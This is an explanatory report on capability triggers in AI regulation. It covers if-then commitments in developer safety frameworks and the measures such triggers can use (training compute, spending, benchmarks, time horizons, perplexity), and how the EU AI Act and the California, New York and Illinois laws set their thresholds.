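# Designing laws and agreements that switch on when AI capabilities change

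## What is a capability trigger, and what is it an alternative to?

A capability trigger is a provision in a law, treaty, contract or company policy that starts, changes or ends an obligation when AI systems reach a stated level of ability. Most legal duties begin on a date, but this kind begins when somebody finds that an AI system can do a particular thing. The simplest version is "if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place", which people in AI policy call an if-then commitment. AI companies wrote the first if-then commitments into their own policies in 2023.

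A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, though each statute that uses the phrase has its own definition. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten, such as 10^26. An evaluation is a test or set of tests of what a model can do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy listing capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires.

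### One clause, taken apart

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a clause on biological and chemical weapons that contains nearly every part of a trigger. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in the field, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then keep the model under strong security controls, and must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company.

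OpenAI aims to measure how much difference the model makes to the novice. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do without the model, and OpenAI fixed that baseline at the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were last year's tools, each new model might look like a small improvement, and novices could become steadily more dangerous without any single model crossing the line. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar baseline in its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The suggested comparison in its clause on novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

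Nobody can directly test whether a model helps novices build a weapon, since that would mean asking them to build one. OpenAI instead uses a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the real concern. Its automated tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. If doubt remains, the company can turn to slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour. The threshold itself is defined in words, and the scores are evidence of whether a model has crossed it.

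Some rules use a numerical threshold instead of a capability trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group of experts advising the state, defines a threshold as a comparison between a quantity and a value, such as training compute against 10^26 operations, and whoever exceeds the value faces more scrutiny. A compute threshold is easy to check, but LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using it only as a filter that prompts a closer look.

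A person or body, called the certifier, must then officially determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI certifies its own models through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders that reviews the test results and makes the finding. Senior leadership can approve or reject the safeguards the group recommends, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

OpenAI's text calls for "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence and doesn't specify how confident the certifier must be. In at least one case the company has acted well short of certainty. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. It tightened security and paused the internal work on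 Astra that fell short of the new controls. It did not declare that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. A rule-out standard applies this approach generally, treating the trigger as met unless the evidence shows that it has not been.

The limits of testing are a technical reason to favour such a standard. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, Holden Karnofsky explains that developers mostly test for abilities that are easier than the dangerous ones, such as answering hard biology questions. A model that fails such a test is unlikely to be much use as an adviser on weapons, but a pass rarely proves that a model is dangerous, so a certifier who waits for proof may wait a long time.

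OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards before release at the High threshold, and for halting further development at the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy and request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Under a statute, such a complaint would more likely go to a regulator or a court.

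OpenAI's policy also lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. A company can also amend its policy. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was amending this one.

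### Other ways to time a rule

Suppose a legislature wants to require developers of frontier models to protect their model weights from theft. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it. This requirement could take effect in different ways.

| Type of clause | How the duty would run | What somebody must decide later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force at once | From today | Nothing |
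| Fixed start date, a simple form of sunrise | From 1 January 2028 | Nothing |
| Sunset | From today until the end of 2030, unless the legislature renews it | Whether to renew |
| Periodic review | From today, with a fresh look every two years | Whether to change it, and how |
| Capability trigger | Once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | Whether any model can |
| Trigger with a backstop date | Once a model can do that, and in any case from 1 January 2030 | Whether any model can, until the date arrives |

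Immediate rules and fixed dates are easy to administer and leave little to argue about. The European Union chose fixed dates for its AI Act. But lawmakers must guess, perhaps years ahead, when the duty will be needed.

If the legislature is too busy or deadlocked to act, a duty with a sunset clause expires, while a duty with only a review clause continues. A backstop date sets a similar default for a trigger, by starting the duty on that date even if nobody has settled whether the trigger has been met. Without it, a developer could put off the duty for as long as it could prolong a dispute about its model. The legislature still has to guess the right date, but guessing too late does less harm than it would with a date alone, because the trigger can start the duty sooner.

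Triggers also need reviews, as LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in its comments on the draft of the California report. A threshold can catch systems that turn out to need no special attention and at the same time miss systems that do, for example because better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. LawAI warned that updating mechanisms tend to drop out of bills unless someone champions them, and noted that the final draft of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models, had almost none.

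A trigger can switch a duty off as well as on. Examples are OpenAI's provision about rivals and the escape clause that Karnofsky suggested for early voluntary commitments, under which a company may stop complying if somebody who ignores the commitments is close to building a more capable model. The two kinds of trigger need opposite handling when the evidence is unclear. If the trigger starts a safeguard, it is safer to treat the threshold as reached, because the harm comes from a missed trigger, a threshold that a model has reached but nobody has declared. If the trigger ends a safeguard, it is safer to treat the threshold as not yet reached, because the harm comes from a false trigger, one declared too soon. A law that used a rule-out standard for both would be strict about imposing safeguards and lax about removing them.

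### Too early or too late

Triggers are harder to administer than dates, and the case for them is that lawmakers know little in advance about how AI will develop. Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, describes the familiar dilemma in *Adaptive AI Laws*. Legislators who act too early may discourage discoveries. If they wait too long, the technology may already be doing harm, and the people it has made rich will be ready to capture the regulators. Skladany wants legislatures to pass laws now that stay mostly inactive until AI advances. Some duties would have hard triggers and others sliding scales, so that obligations increase as models become more capable. Companies would also benefit, because they would know ahead of time what a given gain in capability would require of them.

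Some of Skladany's examples are triggered by changes in society rather than by AI capabilities. One set of laws (more unemployment benefit, higher taxes on the rich) would take effect if AI causes job losses, and a different set if it brings job growth. Such changes may lag well behind what a model can do in a test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates three events that may fall years apart: a demonstration that a system can do something, its use in practice, and a transformation of society. On this view, rules about dangerous abilities should mainly follow the demonstration, because waiting for widespread use would be too late. Support for research, infrastructure and training should not wait for any trigger, since stopping and starting it is expensive.

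Even for dangerous abilities, a capability threshold can help a regulator decide when to examine a model but may not settle what to do about it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the harms and benefits of releasing model weights, calls such a threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if, say, attackers can easily get a substitute for one of them, or if defenders can put one to use faster. The right response may depend on facts that nobody had when the legislature wrote the clause.

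### The if-then proposal and an early objection

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy set out capability levels with matching safeguards, which the company called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next level. Anthropic defined the nearer levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, because it could not yet work out the right safeguards for models several generations away. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in 2024. That year, sixteen companies said they would publish similar frameworks by the 2025 AI summit in France.

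Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea in 2023, and the Carnegie Endowment primer introduced it to new readers. He defined an if-then commitment as one that requires a developer to have stated safeguards in place once a model has a stated ability, and to delay deployment or development if they are not ready. His example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The primer's notes describe someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, whom the model gives a "substantial chance" of success, for instance above 10 percent. The developer could release such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. If the developer could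 do neither, it should not keep the model.

The primer's political argument was that people who disagree about the future can still sign the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive can expect to do little more than testing. This works only if both sides accept the same test, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the tests were new. He also thought the approach was a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He thought voluntary promises would not hold against commercial pressure in the long run, and he sketched a path from company experiments to industry standards and outside audits, and then to regulation perhaps two years or so later. Karnofsky (2024) proposed candidate thresholds that December.

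Whether to write such commitments into law straight away was a separate question. A 2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer considered leaving the commitments voluntary, requiring companies to write and follow their own, or having the government write them. It favored the second option. It argued that companies under competitive pressure would ignore promises that nobody enforced, and that a legislature that waited for a model to cross a threshold might need another 24 months to pass a law. But it considered putting particular commitments into statute premature, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or how to reduce the danger. Karnofsky similarly wanted policymakers to encourage commitments but thought it "likely too early" to prescribe specific ones.

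Experience since then has mostly supported the worry about specifics. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, still does not specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

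The commitments did change behaviour, though. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it switched on the stricter safeguards in May 2025 while still unsure that they were needed. A company can choose to act despite that doubt, but a regulator trying to force an unwilling company to act under a statute that required proof would have needed evidence that Anthropic's own testers could not provide. California, New York and the European Union have since moved closer to the middle course and have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks.

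## What can a trigger measure?

A law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks must define "frontier developer". A threshold stated in words, such as "can help a novice make a known biological weapon", needs some way to measure whether an AI system meets it. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have used or proposed seven main measures.

| Measure | How to compute it | Who holds the data | Earliest reading |
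|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Add up the arithmetic operations used in training | The developer, and its cloud provider if it rents chips | An estimate before training starts |
| Development cost | Multiply the computing time by its price | The developer | An estimate before training starts |
| The company's revenue or research spending | Take it from the accounts or the budget | The developer and its auditors | Before any particular model exists |
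| Test score | Count the share of questions or tasks the model gets right | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer | Once there is a model to test |
| Length of task completed | Find the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time | The evaluator, mainly METR | Once there is a model to test |
| Perplexity | Average how well the model predicts text it has not seen | The developer | During training |
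| Observed harm | Count deaths, losses or incidents | Victims, hospitals, insurers, police | After the harm |

The measures available earliest are also the least directly related to what most of these rules address. A regulator can look at a company's budget before anyone has trained a model, but nobody can tell from a budget whether the model will be good at designing weapons. A test measures that much more directly, but only once the model exists. Drafters have to trade early warning against how directly a trigger measures capability, and in the first laws they chose early warning.

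### Why compute came first

According to LawAI, the first working compute threshold was in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked when he returned to office. The European Union and the drafters of SB 1047 soon chose compute as a measure too.

The technical reason for using training compute as a trigger is that a language model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions, falls smoothly and predictably as compute rises. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. Models with lower loss also tend to do better at real tasks. LawAI lists practical reasons too. Every leading model requires a great deal of compute, which can be measured without relying on judgment. The developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Because that much compute costs millions of dollars, a high threshold does not affect universities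 and small companies.

Even then, the link between training compute and ability was loose. Versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then scores rose abruptly. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for near misses makes steady progress look sudden. That doesn't help a regulator much, because a dangerous ability often does harm only when the model gets the answer right.

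SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations was a rough guess. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research had found models above it especially likely to be dangerous. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

### How the link to ability weakened

LawAI cites research estimating that improvements in language model algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. Three years at that rate make four doublings, so a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a sixteenth of the compute, around 6 × 10^24 operations, and stay far below the threshold. Meanwhile, as the price of compute falls, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and the threshold starts to cover models well behind the frontier.

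OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train o1 to work through a problem before replying. Many people had expected the company's next leading model to be a much larger GPT-4 instead. o1 was far ahead of other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and even o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, and people disagree about whether it would have covered o1.

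These reasoning models also perform better when they use more compute to answer a question. This "inference compute" doesn't count towards a training threshold. A user who pays for more of it gets a more capable system from the same weights, so the model no longer has a single level of ability that its training compute could indicate. A developer can also run dozens of small models in parallel on parts of one problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against assuming that such a group is safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

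Counting the operations has also become harder. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, used to take about 99 percent of training compute. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers estimated that post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, took 10 to 20 percent, and they expected that share to grow. LawAI found no agreed standard for which operations to count. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, so the same model can have two different figures.

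Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to treat a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy, and a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a developer using a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then training a new model on that design with too little compute to reach the threshold. Should the new model be regulated because a regulated model helped design it? Lawyers could settle any of these questions, but different states might reach different answers.

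Legal scholars use the term "governance misspecification" for the general fault of relying on a proxy that does not track a rule's purpose. Sometimes the drafters chose a poor proxy, and sometimes they chose a reasonable one that changes in the technology made unreliable. SB 1047's threshold was meant to identify models that might cause a catastrophe. Had the bill become law, OpenAI could have released o1-mini in full compliance without meeting any of the requirements for covered models, and nothing in the statute would have revealed the problem.

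LawAI advises using compute only as a filter to decide which models get a closer look. That review can clear harmless models caught by the threshold, but dangerous models below it are never reviewed. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this when a model's abilities also depend on factors that compute doesn't measure. Still, Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, concede that nobody has devised a better technical proxy based on the model itself.

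### Counting money

A late amendment to SB 1047 was meant to fix the bill's compute threshold by covering a model only if its training compute also cost at least $100 million. This adjusts for cheaper chips, because the amount of compute that $100 million buys rises as prices fall. It doesn't adjust for better algorithms, which make a given ability cheaper to reach, so a small, efficient model would have fallen below the cost threshold as easily as the compute threshold. Developers also keep their own accounts and would have had a say in which costs belonged to which model.

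In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They don't insist on that figure, and they say a legislature could count only compute spending.

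One argument for basing a trigger on the company rather than the model is that companies change more slowly. A legislator with no technical background can keep track of which five or ten firms spend billions on AI, but not of how they train their models. Many American banking rules already depend on the bank's size, because a failure inside the bank can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is much more like banking.

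Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or hire an insider who sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks the knowledge to make biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it, and the danger might come from using the two together. If a law applies to a company only once a dangerous ability is discovered, the company is better off not looking for one, and the public currently depends on companies to look. A spending trigger doesn't create this incentive.

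The proposal's weakness is that spending shows who might build a dangerous model, but not whether or when anyone has. A company past the $1 billion mark would have the same status before and after its models became dangerous. The proposal would still need another test to determine when stronger safeguards were due, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that particular requirements might depend on a model's properties. Efficiency is also a problem, because if AI systems take over much of the research, a small company might do for $50 million what used to cost $1 billion. The sample clause also counts only research that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at something like human reasoning across many subjects, so a company could dispute that its research has that aim.

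Revenue is easier to establish than research spending because auditors already check it, and some state laws combine it with a compute threshold. But it is a worse guide to a developer's AI capabilities. A start-up can train a frontier model on investors' money before it has sold anything, and a large retailer with a mediocre chatbot has more revenue than most AI laboratories.

### Tests, and how soon they expire

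A test of what a model can do avoids most of this, but tests become too easy as models improve. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that models solve so much of it that it can no longer distinguish between them. A legislature that set a trigger at 90 percent in July 2025 might have expected it to last into the 2030s, but a model would have reached it within fourteen months.

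A saturated test can still be used for a trigger that only has to operate once, since the score did pass 90 percent, but not for a series of thresholds with increasingly strict duties, because scores have no room to rise to the next threshold. Even without saturation, equal distances between thresholds may not represent equal improvements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A model that goes from 5 to 50 percent on a test need not have improved as much as one that goes from 50 to 95.

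Tests also cover some abilities much better than others. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration on its metrics was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models directly against those checks. Progress may be slower in work that is hard to check. A trigger that used a mathematics score as a measure of general ability would probably switch on too early for some dangers and might be unrelated to others.

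METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure capability in a more natural unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the length of a task to the chance that the model completes it. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. As METR (2026) explained in January, a five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for five hours, and the model usually finishes these tasks much faster than a person.

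A time horizon measured in hours has no upper limit, but METR has a limited supply of long tasks with which to measure it. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The newsletter Understanding AI explained that the interval was so wide because METR places a model between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

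Suppose a law had set its threshold at a time horizon of eight hours, one working day. If the law required proof that a model had reached the threshold, neither model would have triggered it, since even Opus 4.6 might have had a horizon of only 5.3 hours. If the law applied unless someone could rule out eight hours, both would have triggered it, since nobody could rule out 20 hours even for Opus 4.5. The choice of standard would have decided whether the law applied, and the law would have treated both models the same either way.

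The choice of curve also affects the measured horizon. METR (2026) calculated in March that reasonable alternatives to its usual curve would lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Its test set then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in August METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A law would also have to name the kind of task, because horizons for work that involves looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work.

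METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and Newsroom America summarised the results in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also concluded in the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

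Benchmark horizons may carry over poorly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the tasks differ and the benchmark estimates are reconstructions, but they are large enough that a trigger meant to start when AI can do most research would probably operate much too early if it relied on benchmark horizons. This is a smaller worry for a rule about dangerous abilities, since a false trigger does less harm than a missed one.

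### Waiting for harm

A trigger could measure actual harm instead of a proxy for it. SB 1047 defined "critical harms" as certain outcomes that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, although it used the definition to specify what developers had to guard against, not as a trigger. A harm trigger would give no warning, which rules it out for biological weapons. It would also be slow to switch on after the harm occurred, because investigators would have to establish that an AI system had made the difference.

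A trigger based on fraud losses or job losses could work reasonably well for harm that builds up through many small incidents, provided that somebody collects the figures and society can bear the first losses.

### Perplexity

The newest candidate is older than most of the tests, since engineers have long used it to follow training. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model has read "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5, and then gives "chocolate" 0.1. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

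(1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.53

This average is the log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss in the scaling laws. Perplexity is the number *e* raised to that power, here about 4.6. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. A better model has lower values on both measures. It might give the three words probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 1.23 and a perplexity of 3.4.

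On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity trend for its own models for the first time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that all developers should report the measure and that it could be one basis for shared limits on development. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick 2026), on a German AI site, lists the main values, which OpenAI measured on a set of its internal code. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for current models, and a newer model reached about 0.76. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from about 37 to about 47 percent.

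Pachocki argues that tests of particular skills saturate quickly, while perplexity has remained the same measure for years and each large drop in it has come with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step, and the model at 0.76 produced results on open mathematics problems. Perplexity would also give earlier warning than a test score, because a developer can watch the loss fall during pretraining.

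It is less clear what this measure would warn of. Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones and suspects nobody may be testing for them yet. He also acknowledges that each laboratory measures on its own data, that nobody knows how low the number can go, and that it doesn't capture any gains developers make after pretraining.

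*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that OpenAI's log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning models, so a trigger based on perplexity alone would have missed it. Compute thresholds missed o1's gains for the same reason.

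Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much models improve without a change in perplexity. He related the scores of 19 reasoning models on an index of many benchmarks to their log-perplexity and release date. The models, whose weights anyone can download, were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open models were gaining 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of the progress (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) would have continued even if perplexity had not changed. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies exactly to the leading closed models, especially if a limit pushed every developer into post-training.

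Another objection, from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their progress. Ivanov's data weaken this objection, because he got much the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other text.

Comparing perplexity across laboratories looks like the easiest of the problems to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for everyone. They are more worried about developers changing how they train. A company might have good engineering reasons to start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to cut text into tokens differently. Its perplexity would then no longer be comparable with the figures used to set the limit, and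 an auditor would have to read the training code to detect the change.

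## Which AI laws already depend on capability?

The European Union's law on frontier models uses training compute as a measure, while the laws in California, New York and Illinois use both training compute and company revenue. All four laws also refer to what a model can do. In the EU, the European Commission, the Union's executive body, can overrule the developer's judgment of this. In the three states, the company judges its own models against thresholds that it wrote.

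### The EU's test of high-impact capabilities

The EU's AI Act classes the most powerful models as general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The companies that provide them have extra duties, such as evaluating the models and reporting serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

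Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes that open the EU AI Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition compares models with each other and has no baseline year, a model that matches the best today could fall outside it next year without losing any ability, if its rivals improve. OpenAI's High threshold for biology instead describes a particular kind of help with a weapon, measured against the tools available in 2021, so a model that meets it today will still meet it in five years.

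Nobody has to make this comparison for every model, because the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The presumption stands until somebody disproves it, so it works much like a rule-out standard. A provider can contest the classification, but only with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to a summary of the Commission's guidelines by Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

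Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the legal test, or of learning that it will. The duty can start before the model qualifies because, according to Recital 112, companies allocate computing power well before a large training run. Suppose that in March a developer commits enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 operations starting in June. Its two weeks arguably begin in March, before there is a model to test, so a trigger based on a test score could not start the duty that early.

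The provider can include arguments for an exemption in its notice. If the Commission finds them too weak, the model stays in the class. If the Commission learns of a model that the provider didn't report, it can classify the model itself. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

The Commission can also designate models below 10^25, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it must consider, including the model's parameter count, training data, compute, and the kinds of input and output it handles. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, how independently the model can work and which tools it can use. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has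 new reasons.

This power comes closer than anything else in the four laws to letting a regulator act on ability itself. The Commission could use it on a small, efficient model such as o1-mini, which compute thresholds miss. But the criteria mix ability with size and popularity, and they set no score at which a model qualifies. A provider therefore can't predict whether the Commission will designate its model, so it loses the advance notice that Skladany counted as one of the benefits of triggers for companies.

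The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk AI systems. Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and anything else the provider's employees can reach. It can also make the provider stop logging what the testers do. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

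Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public.

### A number that nobody has changed

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary law that doesn't need a new vote on the Act. It has been slow to use this power.

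*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The Commission was thus giving more attention to compute, a proxy for capability, than to the criteria, which are closer to capability itself. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models would pass the threshold within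 months. The consolidated text of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has become more lenient as algorithms have improved. LawAI estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, which is roughly a factor of eight over the 27 months from the Act's adoption in June 2024 to September 2026. At that rate, a developer could by then match a 2024 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.3 × 10^24, and the Act would not presume that the new model had high-impact capabilities.

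The 10^25 threshold has become stricter relative to the market. LawAI also reports that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of four to five each year up to May 2024. If that pace had continued, compute would have grown by a factor of 23 to 37 over the same 27 months, and a model at 10^25 would be far behind the leaders.

Raising the threshold would fix the second problem but make the first one worse. The Act's definition supports raising it, since high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models. A regulator worried about what a model could help somebody do would want to lower it, because a dangerous ability doesn't become safer when another company's model overtakes it. The Commission would have to decide whether the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models or the dangerous ones.

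### One design in three states

The American thresholds go back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order described the models it targeted by their abilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons or enabling powerful cyberattacks. To make the rule workable, it required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report the training and their safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was only 10^23, an early attempt to match the threshold to a particular danger. The rule ended when President Trump revoked the order, and Congress had never voted on it.

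California, New York and Illinois kept the number in their own laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no federal law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

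| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Company with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
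| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) illustrates this two-stage design. The first stage is a set of numerical tests. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's question about which operations to include. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

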